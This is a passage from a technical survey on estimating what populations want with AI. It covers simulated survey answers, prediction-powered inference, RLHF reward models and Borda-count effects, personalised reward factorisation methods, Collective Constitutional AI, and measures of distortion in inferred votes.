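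Part of this compression is unavoidable, because even an ideal model given only age, sex and politics couldn't tell apart two people who match on all three. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge that such sparse profiles can themselves reduce variety, so their figures don't show how much variety richer profiles would restore. But an agent that has only census data about absent residents has much the same limitation.

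The simulated political divisions also depended on the wording of the prompt. The first version gave a number on the left–right scale without saying which end was which. With that prompt, the pattern of policies that divided the simulated left and right in Chile had a correlation of −0.44 with the real pattern. Labelling the ends "extreme left" and "extreme right" raised the correlation to +0.41, but the variance fell from 6.2% to 1.6% of the real variance. Swapping the order of the two policies, which shouldn't matter, changed 12% to 31% of choices across the main tests in the three countries.

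Other ways of getting predictions from a language model may work better. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that models did better when they estimated a group's whole distribution of answers than when they simulated one person at a time. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) compared models with election surveys from six countries. Estimates based on a model's internal activity were often closer to the surveys than its stated answers were, though the benefit varied by country and by the characteristics used to describe people. Both approaches produce estimates for groups, so neither shows what a particular unsurveyed person thinks.

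### When simulated answers look too precise

A language model can simulate any number of answers, which makes its errors easy to overlook. If 40% of residents support a proposal but 60% of simulated residents do, 10,000 simulated answers give an estimate of 60% with a margin of error of about one point. That margin accounts for random variation among the simulated answers but not for the model's 20-point error.

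Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, propose limiting the number of simulated answers so that the margin of error is wide enough to cover the difference between simulated and real answers. They take similar questions with real answers, calculate a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers to each, and check how often it contains the real average. They then choose the largest k at which the intervals still contain the real average often enough. For yes/no questions, this k can be read as the number of human respondents the model is equivalent to. The method gives a more realistic margin of error but does not correct the estimate itself.

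### Correcting predictions with real answers

*Prediction-powered inference*, introduced under that name by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, corrects the estimate too. The agent predicts an answer for everyone, asks a random sample of people for their real answers, and uses the sample to measure the average error of the predictions. Let $f_i$ be the prediction for person i and $y_i$ the real answer, with 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree". For N people, of whom the agent asks n about one proposal, the estimate is

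$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{asked}} (y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose the model predicts 70% support across the city. Among 400 randomly chosen residents, it predicts 71%, but the actual figure is 62%. The model overestimates support in this sample by 9 points, so the corrected citywide estimate is 61%.

The method is right on average however good or bad the model is. In a random sample, the expected value of the second term is the true approval rate minus the average prediction for everyone, so adding the average prediction gives the true rate. But the agent mustn't train the model on the same answers it uses to measure the error, because the model would fit those answers too well. It can split the answers into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

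Better predictions make the estimate more precise. If the sample and the people with predictions are separate random samples from the same population, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{q}) = \frac{\text{Var}(y-f)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

The last term is tiny when N is large. An estimate from ordinary sampling has variance Var(y)/n, so predictions help if the errors y − f vary less than the answers themselves. For an evenly divided yes/no question, Var(y) is 0.25. If the predictions reduce the remaining variance to 0.16, each real answer is worth 0.25/0.16 ≈ 1.56 answers in an ordinary survey. With 400 real answers, the estimate is then as precise as an ordinary survey with 625, and the margin of error falls from 4.9 points to 3.9.

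Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since 1976. (Angelopoulos and colleagues also note the connection.) Her paper gives a version for a fixed population in which the agent has a prediction for everyone and the people asked are a random subset:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{q}) = \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S_e^2}{n},$$

where $S_e^2$ is the variance of the errors across the population. If the agent asks everybody, n = N and the variance is zero, as it should be.

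Mozer also warns against using a single correction for different groups. Suppose the model overestimates support among tenants by 10 points and underestimates it among homeowners by 10. In a city with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel, so the overall estimate needs no correction, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by 20 points. A larger sample doesn't fix this, so the agent has to measure the error separately for each group, which requires enough real answers from each.

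### How many answers predictions can save

A remaining variance of 0.16 is hard to reach. It requires a model that gives half the population an 80% chance of agreeing and the other half a 20% chance, with both figures correct. Such a model predicts 80% of individual votes correctly. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy, again for an evenly divided question and a large population.

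| Votes predicted correctly | Remaining variance | Value of each real answer | Answers needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 385 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 1.04 | 369 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 1.19 | 323 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.56 | 246 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.78 | 139 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.26 | 73 |

The table assumes that the model predicts probabilities. Simulated respondents usually give a plain yes or no, which is less informative. If 80% of these answers are right and the mistakes are balanced, the remaining variance is 0.20, so each real answer is worth only 1.25 real answers used without predictions. At 75% accuracy the predictions add nothing, and below that they make the estimate less precise than it would be without them.

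The remedy is to multiply each prediction by a number λ, chosen to minimise the variance. The agent ignores the predictions when λ = 0 and uses them in full when λ = 1. For yes/no predictions with 80% accuracy, the best λ is 0.6, which reduces the variance to 0.16. With the 57% agreement of the best simulated Chileans, each real answer would be worth only about 1.02 answers used without predictions, even at the best λ.

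*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of λ in practice. The researchers used language models to simulate answers to three American survey questions, on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, and corrected the results with 100 real answers to each. Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the simulation method. With λ = 1, the corrected estimates were only as precise, on average, as estimates from 57 to 68 real answers alone, so adding the simulated answers reduced precision. With a tuned λ, the errors fell to between 3% and 5%, and the estimates were as precise as if there had been 1% to 7% more real answers and no simulated ones. For a fixed number of real answers, it was best to use most of them for correction rather than for training the model.

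The largest gain for any one question was 14%. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, found similar gains across 83 questions from two large American surveys. They predicted answers from characteristics such as age, education, occupation and income, which are also available for more than three million people in a census survey. Models trained on earlier waves of the same surveys made each answer worth 12.2% more for health questions and 7.5% more for opinion questions. The gains from language models were below 3%.

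A gain of 7.5% saves 27 of the 385 answers that plain sampling needs. Some opinions are easier to predict, and the gain for a question on legalising marijuana was more than 20%. Language models may also be more useful for new questions with no past answers to learn from. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people's answers. Wei and Zhu suggest that richer information, such as people's earlier survey responses, could increase the gains. That fits the Brazilian result, where a person's own choices helped more than demographics.

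Prediction-powered inference measures the model's error only on people who answer, and Wei and Zhu warn that it can't correct for unmeasured differences between those who answer and those who don't. In the example about trust in the council, it would still estimate 60% support instead of 50%. An agent therefore needs real answers from hard-to-reach people as well as good predictions.

Even with predictions, the number of answers needed also grows in proportion to the number of proposals. Each proposal needs its own random answers, because you can't infer a model's average error on school admissions from its error on bike lanes. With 80% accuracy, 1,000 proposals would need 246,000 answers, compared with 385,000 without predictions. For absent residents, predictions are therefore more useful for deciding what to ask than for replacing the answers. If the city used them to narrow the list to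 ten proposals, it could ask 246 randomly chosen residents to vote on all ten, which would take each person less than two minutes. Nearly all of them would have to reply for this to work.

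## Training AI systems on the preferences of many people

A company that trains a chatbot faces a vote matrix with almost unlimited columns, because people could have a preference about every possible answer to every possible prompt. Language models build text from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) puts the vocabulary of modern models at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Even with 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token texts. Data efficiency, NK/n, means little here, since K can be as large as one likes.

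The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A company shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. It uses their choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). The company then trains its chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

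A reward model uses elicited preferences to predict choices that nobody has made. But the standard version gives each answer a single score for everyone, so it merges all the rows of the matrix into one.

### What a single score erases

Suppose 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, the short answer wins 60% of them, and the best-fitting difference in score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A population of identical people who each chose the short answer 60% of the time would produce the same data and the same scores. A chatbot trained to get the highest score would give everyone short answers, so 40% of users would get the kind they like less.

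With more than two answers, the majority doesn't always win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled comparisons from people who differ lead to a ranking by *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is its average share of wins against the alternatives. If p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and there are m answers, then

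$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b p(a,b),$$

where an answer compared with itself counts as one half. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches the real one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores end up in the same order as the Borda counts.

For example, suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

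| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also notes that a Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head. In this example, that helps the minority, and B is arguably a good compromise. But A would win if the comparisons left out C, which hardly anyone wants.

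The majority could also get A by lying. If they claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who compare answers for a company may have this incentive to lie, even if no one tells them they are taking part in a vote.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training sets cover a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that a chatbot, unlike an election, has no fixed list of candidates, and its answers change as the company collects data. So pooled training is best understood as approximating Borda count over the answers the company happened to compare.

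### When some people care much more than others

Comparisons also don't show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 20 units. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but users reject the information in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it below other content.

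If the low-income students gained only two units, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 units, but the comparisons would be exactly the same, so no method could use these data to distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to identify the answer with the highest average benefit. However, the reward model does rank answers by average benefit if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about most other advice.

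Their own method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range is a sign that people disagree or judge by different standards. They tested it on comparisons in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which standard applied to each comparison. The model detected the conflict, as the answers explained only 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone.

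The team then used the ranges to avoid risky answers, testing this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful ones. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A version of the new model that scored each answer near the bottom of its range did so for 13%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. The method is useful for finding contested answers, but it can't be used to identify which users hold which view.

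### One shared model and a short vector for each person

A company that records who made each comparison can keep the rows of the matrix separate. The probability that person i prefers answer a to answer b becomes

$$P_i(a \succ b) = \sigma\bigl(w_i \cdot (f(a) - f(b))\bigr).$$

Here f takes a prompt and an answer and returns a short list of r scores, and $w_i$ is a list of r weights for person i. The company learns f from everyone's comparisons and learns only $w_i$ from person i's own. Much like STUMP, this is a latent factor model with factors calculated from text, but it is trained on choices between answers.

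Suppose f gives each answer two scores, which turn out to track brevity and warmth. Answer a has scores of 2 and 0, and answer b has 0 and 1. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a leaning of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 towards a, which gives an 80% chance of choosing it. A user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 has a leaning of −0.4 and a 40% chance of choosing a.

In LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, an existing reward model first turns each prompt and answer into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. In their experiments, f is a table of weights that converts this embedding into r scores. For a million users and r = 5, the number of unknowns is:

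| | Shared weights | Weights per user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate linear model for each user | 0 | 4,096 | 4.1 billion |
| A shared f and a vector for each user | 20,480 | 5 | 5.0 million |

Sharing weights across users cuts the total number of weights by a factor of about 800. But if each user makes four comparisons, the resulting four million answers are plenty to estimate the shared weights but provide less than one answer per personal weight. Four comparisons also have only 16 possible outcomes, so if everyone gets the same four questions, a company could distinguish at most 16 types of user.

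When a new user arrives, the company keeps f fixed and finds the weights that best explain the user's choices. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick to solve. Learning f and the weights together is less stable, because many combinations fit equally well. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) starts from the strongest patterns in the table of observed choices and adds a penalty on large personal weights. Without these steps, the results varied much more from one training run to the next.

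### How the methods differ

Two methods from 2024 share information in other ways. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) models each user as preferring answers close to their own ideal point in a space of answers. Variational preference learning (VPL; Poddar and colleagues, 2024) trains a network, called an encoder, to convert a user's past choices into a vector that the reward model uses.

Newer methods try to learn more from very few choices. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes meta reward modelling (MRM), which learns a good starting value for the personal weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) proposes VRF, which also tracks the uncertainty about each user. The table includes PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues' method.

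| Method | What users share | What is personal | What happens with a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL (2024) | Prototype users and a space of answers | A mix of the prototypes | The company fits the mix |
| VPL (2024) | An encoder and a reward model | A vector | The encoder calculates the vector |
| LoRe (2025) | The scores f | Weights | The company fits the weights |
| PReF (2025) | The scores f | Weights | The company chooses 10–20 informative questions and fits the weights |
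| MRM (2026) | The scores f and starting weights | Adjusted weights | The company adjusts the starting weights in one or a few steps |
| VRF (2026) | The scores f, an encoder and typical preference styles | A position with a measure of uncertainty | The encoder finds the position and converts it into weights |

These differences affect how long each method takes for large populations. Lee and colleagues estimate that finding the weights of a million users takes less than ten minutes with VRF and more than 30 hours with PReF, not counting the time the language model needs to read the users' choices.

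### What a few comparisons achieve with real users

PRISM is the most demanding of the common tests. It contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on their own conversations with 21 language models. After removing people with few conversations, Bose and colleagues had about four comparisons from each new user to learn from. They reported that LoRe predicted these users' other choices with 71% accuracy, ten points higher than a single shared model. Two teams have since run LoRe as a baseline for their own methods. The table shows all three sets of results for new users.

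| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 61.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| The team's own new method | (LoRe) | 65.2% (MRM) | 61.6% (VRF) |

In both later tests, LoRe did slightly worse than the single model. Lee and colleagues used a different language model, but Cai and colleagues used embeddings from the same family of reward models as Bose and colleagues, with the same rule for excluding people and the same number of random splits. Differences in set-up therefore can't easily explain the eight-point difference in LoRe's accuracy. Every team's own method came first in its own test, perhaps because teams tune their own methods more carefully than their rivals'. Until someone independent repeats the comparison, it seems more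 realistic to expect a gain of about one point than ten. Even MRM's lead comes partly from newer embeddings, since it scored 64.9% with the older ones.

People may want different things even though the gain was small. Four comparisons are very little evidence, and PRISM's participants judged answers in their own conversations, so two people almost never compared the same pair. If one person prefers a short answer about tax and another prefers a long answer about grief, the difference could come from the people or the subjects. Shenfeld and colleagues needed several opinions on each pair, so they used language models to simulate the users and generate 50 opinions for each prompt. Their PRISM results therefore show how well PReF predicts the preferences of simulated users.

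More data from each person helps somewhat. In one dataset, 40 people each made thousands of comparisons between summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site. Cai and colleagues trained on 100 comparisons from each existing user. With 50 comparisons from each new user, they measured 68.6% accuracy for LoRe, 69.6% for MRM and 67.8% for the single model.

Gains are much larger with simulated users. On PersonalLLM, Bose and colleagues measured 93.3% for LoRe and 86.4% for the single model when the users were most diverse, with nine comparisons from each new user. But PersonalLLM simulates each user with a weighted average of the scores of ten existing reward models, so these users follow the formula for $P_i$ by construction, except that their choices contain no noise. Good results therefore show that the method can recover this structure where it exists, but they are not evidence that real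 people's preferences have it.

Averages can also hide people the model serves badly. Cai and colleagues report that MRM was right only about 38% of the time for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, which is worse than a coin toss. They attribute such results to users with unusual or inconsistent preferences. But chance could explain much of this low accuracy. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone, and each person had ten test comparisons, it would still be right only about 37% of the time for the unluckiest tenth. To check whether a group is really worse off, researchers have to identify its members from one set of choices and measure the model's accuracy on another.

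### Better questions and better use of the answers

PReF chooses each pair of answers to most reduce its uncertainty about the user's weights. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. They also compared PReF with the 2024 methods on simulated users who each had two traits, such as a liking for short or formal answers. After 5, 10 and 20 choices, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%, VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%, and PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61%. VPL was as good as PReF after five choices but did not improve after the tenth. In the paper's text, these scores measure how well each method predicts choices, but the table's caption calls them win rates against unpersonalised answers.

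Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons to teach the system their preferences, then chose 15 times between an ordinary answer from GPT-4o and a version adapted to their weights. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The result is encouraging, especially because PReF had learned f from simulated users. But the volunteers never saw answers adapted to someone else's weights, so part of the gain may come from changes that nearly everyone likes.

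A company could skip the weights and put a user's past choices in the prompt of a reward model trained to use them. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a serious problem with this approach. When they swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the past choices, which turns a user into someone with the opposite tastes, only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The models did use the past choices, but apparently not to learn the user's tastes. On one dataset, including the past choices raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new data was only 53%. The researchers suspect that the models relied on cues such as which questions the user had asked before.

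Their alternative, P-TTT, uses each past choice to change some of the reward model's internal weights. The change depends on the difference between the model's representations of the chosen and rejected answers, so swapping the labels reverses it. With P-TTT, 78% of the correct predictions changed after the swap. It was also the most accurate method in all their tests, beating the next best, usually MRM, by about four points on average. However, all the users were simulated, so it is not yet known whether P-TTT does better with real people.

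### Asking for rules instead of comparisons

A company can also ask people how a chatbot should behave in general. *Constitutional AI*, a method developed at Anthropic, trains a language model to follow a written list of principles, called its constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that such a list is easier for the public to understand and debate than thousands of individual choices by paid workers.

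Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to help write such a constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the project. *C3AI* (2025) summarises the steps:

1. People suggest guidelines for the behaviour of an AI system and vote on them.
2. The team selects guidelines based on the votes.
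3. The team groups and rewrites them by hand to form a constitution.
4. The team trains a model on the constitution and evaluates it.

Asking people to vote on rules keeps the list of questions manageable. If 1,000 people vote on 100 rules, plain sampling needs at most 38,500 votes, or about 39 per person, to estimate every rule's approval to within five percentage points. NK/n is then only 2.6, but the trained model can apply the rules to any number of prompts. Most of the inference happens when the model works out what a rule implies for a particular answer.

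According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the model trained on the public's constitution performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own. This suggests that public input need not make a model less capable, but it doesn't show that the people who voted would approve of the model's answers. Two people can both support "be impartial" and disagree about whether a given answer is impartial. *C3AI* points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

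Rules don't remove disagreement either. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose apply to everyone. In the earlier example, 60% of people would support "give short answers", which could impose the same result as the single reward model. But people can also propose "ask users how much detail they want", which both groups might accept. They couldn't express this by choosing between a short answer and a detailed one.

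### One policy for everyone

Personal weights let each user get the short or detailed answers they prefer, but they don't settle cases in which one person's answer affects others. Someone who asks how to make a dangerous chemical may want full instructions, but the answer also affects the neighbours. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that MRM has no safeguard for such cases and suggest combining personal rewards with shared safety limits. Somebody would still have to set those limits, which people disagree about.

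A company that has everyone's weights can predict how each person would score any policy, but it still needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose 60% of people have weights of 1 and 0, the other 40% have weights of 0 and 1, and there are three possible policies.

| Policy | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
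| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Most people prefer A, B has the highest average, and C is best for the worst-off group. A single reward model trained on pooled comparisons of these policies would rank A highest, and A also has the highest Borda count. If the company has weights for each person, it can at least see the alternatives and choose a rule openly.

Averaging the scores also gives more influence to people with larger weights. LoRe makes each person's weights add up to one. PReF doesn't, and its penalty on large weights keeps a person's weights close to zero until they have given enough answers to justify larger ones. Suppose the 40% have answered fewer questions, so the model estimates their weights at half the true size. The averages become 2.4 for A, 2.2 for B and 2.0 for C, and A wins. In a personalised chatbot, the smaller weights would only make predictions for these users less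 confident, but in a collective decision they reduce these users' influence on the result.

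## How inference changes the picture of what a population wants

Wrong predictions can change a collective decision even when most predictions are right. Suppose a model predicts how ten residents would vote on four proposals, and the city then learns their real votes. Most of the 40 predictions may be correct, but if the errors fall mainly on one proposal, they could change its result.

| Proposal | Real approval | Supporters predicted to oppose it | Opponents predicted to support it | Inferred approval |
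|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer library hours | 80% | 4 | 0 | 40% |
| Bus lanes | 60% | 2 | 2 | 60% |
| Car park | 30% | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Wider road | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The model predicted 30 of the 40 votes correctly, or 75%. It made four errors about the library and four about the bus lanes. The bus lane errors cancelled out, but the library errors all lowered its approval, so the library, the most popular proposal, now seems to lack a majority. Lequeu and colleagues use the same figures, 75% accuracy and a fall in approval from 80% to 40%, to argue that accuracy alone can't show whether inferred votes represent a population well.

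### Why good predictions can give wrong totals

The simplest way to get an approval rate from inferred votes is to count the predicted agreements. Let q be the real approval rate, t the share of real agreements that the model predicts correctly, and d the share of real disagreements that it predicts correctly. The inferred approval rate is then

$$\hat{q} = t\,q + (1-d)(1-q).$$

The first term counts the agreements the model found, and the second counts the disagreements it misclassified as agreements. The total is right only if the number of agreements the model missed equals the second term. The table shows three models' results for a proposal with 80% approval.

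| Agreements predicted correctly | Disagreements predicted correctly | Balanced accuracy | Inferred approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| 60% | 90% | 75% | 50% |

All three models have the same balanced accuracy, but one gives the right approval rate and another makes a popular proposal look evenly split. Researchers who estimate totals from predictions know this problem well. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) notes that an imperfect model can still give a perfect count if its errors cancel out. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) states that simply counting a model's predictions can give a severely biased result, even when accuracy is high.

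If the agent knows t and d, it can correct the count by solving the formula for q:

$$q = \frac{\hat{q} - (1-d)}{t + d - 1}.$$

For the model in the middle row, this gives (0.65 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.8, which is correct. But t and d can vary by proposal and by group, so the agent needs real votes on each proposal that the model hasn't seen.

The middle row's error rates pull every proposal's inferred approval towards 50%. A proposal with 80% approval falls to 65%, and one with 20% rises to 35%. Lequeu and colleagues, drawing on work by Revel and Pénigaud, call a false appearance of disagreement *artificial conflict* and a false appearance of agreement *artificial consensus*. They want inference to avoid both. They take this standard from the political theorist John Dryzek, who argues that deliberation should give an accurate account of what people disagree about, but doesn't have to end the disagreement.

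Turning probabilities into votes can create artificial consensus. Suppose a model can't distinguish between residents and correctly gives each an 80% chance of supporting longer library hours. The best guess for every resident is "agree", which is right 80% of the time but makes approval look unanimous. If the model instead draws each vote at random with an 80% chance of "agree", approval is about 80%, but only 68% of the individual votes are right. An agent that needs only the approval rate can avoid this trade-off by averaging the probabilities, as Bilich and colleagues do in their system for UN mediators.

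Methods for finding common ground can also make a population look more divided than it is. Revel and Pénigaud report that, as far as they understand it, the Community Notes factor model tends to assign people polarised positions even when the votes contain no such division. The peacebuilding project used the same model.

### How Lequeu and colleagues measured distortion

Lequeu and colleagues tested inference on seven consultations from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org, a French civic platform. Together these have about 103,000 participants and 2.25 million votes. They kept only "agree" and "disagree" votes, dropping neutral votes and pairwise choices.

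They compared both kinds of collaborative filtering, nearest neighbours, a factor model without text, STUMP and, on three consultations, the language model Qwen3-8B. They ran the embedding-based methods with both LaBSE and Blair and colleagues' preference-trained embedding. They also tested SBGCL, a neural network that treats people and propositions as points in a network, with votes as positive or negative links between them, and predicts the missing links.

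They used the 70–15–15 split described earlier and kept the version of each trained model with the highest balanced accuracy on the votes set aside for choosing settings. This rule did not select for low distortion, so a different one might have produced better results on the measures below.

The *approval rate hit ratio* checks whether inferred approval rates are plausible given the recorded votes. For each proposition, the researchers calculate a 95% Wilson confidence interval, a range of plausible approval rates that also works for small samples and extreme rates. The hit ratio is the share of propositions whose inferred rate falls within this range:

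$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{q}_j \in \text{CI}_{95}(j)\bigr],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If 40 of 50 recorded votes on a proposal are in favour, the range runs from 67% to 89%. An inferred rate of 75% is a hit, and one of 60% is a miss.

*Consensus distortion* measures how wrong the approval rates of groups are. For proposition j, it is the largest error in any group g:

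$$\text{CD}_j = \max_g \bigl|\hat{q}_{jg} - q_{jg}\bigr|.$$

If inference changes homeowners' approval of a proposition from 70% to 65% and tenants' from 60% to 35%, the distortion is 25 points, the larger of the two errors. Lequeu and colleagues use the largest error because misjudging one group is enough to create a false impression of consensus. They calculate the distortion from held-out votes and average it over propositions.

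*Community stability* checks whether people who voted alike still belong together after inference. The researchers take everyone with at least ten votes, sort them into groups by their recorded votes, and sort them again into the same number of groups using the completed matrix. They compare the results with the adjusted Rand index,

$$\frac{a - e}{m - e},$$

where a is the number of pairs of people who share a group both times, e is the number expected by chance, and m is the number if the two groupings were the same. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. If 13 people from each of two groups of 50 switched places, the score would be 0.22.

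The other two measures compare how well the model predicts votes in different groups. Suppose it predicts 90% of homeowners' agreements correctly and mistakes 30% of their disagreements for agreements, while the figures for tenants are 72% and 45%. Balanced accuracy is 80% for homeowners and 63.5% for tenants, so the *worst-group balanced accuracy* is 63.5%. The *equalized odds ratio* divides the lowest group's figure by the highest group's for each of the two rates, and takes the smaller result. Here the ratios are 72/90 = 0.80 and 30/45 = 0.67, so the score is 0.67. A score of 1 would mean that the error rates were the same for both groups.

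Equal error rates don't guarantee that a model represents groups well. Lequeu and colleagues give an example in which two groups hold opposite views on two propositions, and a model predicts 50% support for each proposition in both groups. The model's errors are equal across the groups, but its predictions no longer show that they disagree. Consensus distortion would reveal this, since if each group were unanimous, its predicted approval rates would be off by 50 points.

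### Accuracy and distortion in the results

The most accurate model, SBGCL, was far from the best at preserving the overall picture.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Preserving the overall picture |
|---|---|---|
| SBGCL | Highest | Fifth on hit ratio and community stability, sixth on consensus distortion |
| STUMP | Slightly lower than SBGCL | Much less distortion than SBGCL, and the best trade-off overall |
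| Collaborative filtering | High | Worst on almost every measure of distortion and fairness, but best on community stability |
| Nearest neighbours | Low | Good on hit ratio and consensus distortion, worst on community stability |

Across all combinations of method and consultation, balanced accuracy accounted for only 5% of the variation in the hit ratio (an R² of 0.05), 13% in consensus distortion between political groups, and 14% in community stability. These regressions pool very different consultations, which could hide a closer relationship within each one. The figure for consensus distortion also rests on only three consultations, because the others had no data on participants' politics. Still, the counting formula shows why a close relationship isn't guaranteed.

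No method reached a hit ratio above 0.95 on any consultation. The factor model without text had the lowest average consensus distortion, at 21.7 points. The best average community stability was 22.9 out of 100, which in a population with two equal groups would mean that about a quarter of people had changed sides. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that current methods do not meet an acceptable standard for democratic use.

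A distortion of 21.7 points matters most for decisions that depend on support within each group. Suppose the city puts a proposal on its short list only if at least 60% of every group supports it. A proposal with 75% support among both homeowners and tenants should qualify, but an error of that size in either group could reduce its inferred support there to 53% and keep it off the list. The same error in the other direction could make a proposal that only 45% of tenants support appear to have enough support in both groups.

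### How many votes per person are enough?

When Lequeu and colleagues raised the number of votes per person from one to 16 and beyond, balanced accuracy, worst-group balanced accuracy and consensus distortion kept improving. The hit ratio and equalized odds ratio barely changed, nor did community stability, which stayed between 0 and 0.18 out of a maximum of 1.

Konya and colleagues claim that the number of elicitations needed per principal stays constant as a population and its list of perspectives grow. These results qualify that claim by showing that the number depends on what the agent has to infer. Five votes per person may be enough for plain accuracy, but an agent that has to infer what each group supports would benefit from more. The results don't refute the claim, because the new tests varied the number of votes in consultations of a fixed size.

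The flat results also raise a problem for data efficiency, which depends on how much error the agent accepts. None of the methods reached a hit ratio of 0.95 even with all the available votes, so nobody can calculate their efficiency if the agent requires that ratio. Lequeu and colleagues suggest that several of the models' limitations are structural rather than due to a lack of votes. That may be right, but some of the measures could also stay flat for reasons that have little to do with the models.

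### How much the measures can show

The hit ratio assumes that the people who voted on a proposition are a fair sample of all participants. Suppose a meeting has 500 homeowners, 90% of whom support a proposal, and 500 tenants, 30% of whom do. Overall support is 60%. If 150 homeowners and 50 tenants vote on it, recorded approval is 75%, and the Wilson interval runs from about 69% to 80%. A model that predicted every missing vote perfectly would give an approval rate of 60%, which is outside that interval and counts as a miss, while a model that reproduced the imbalance would count as a hit.

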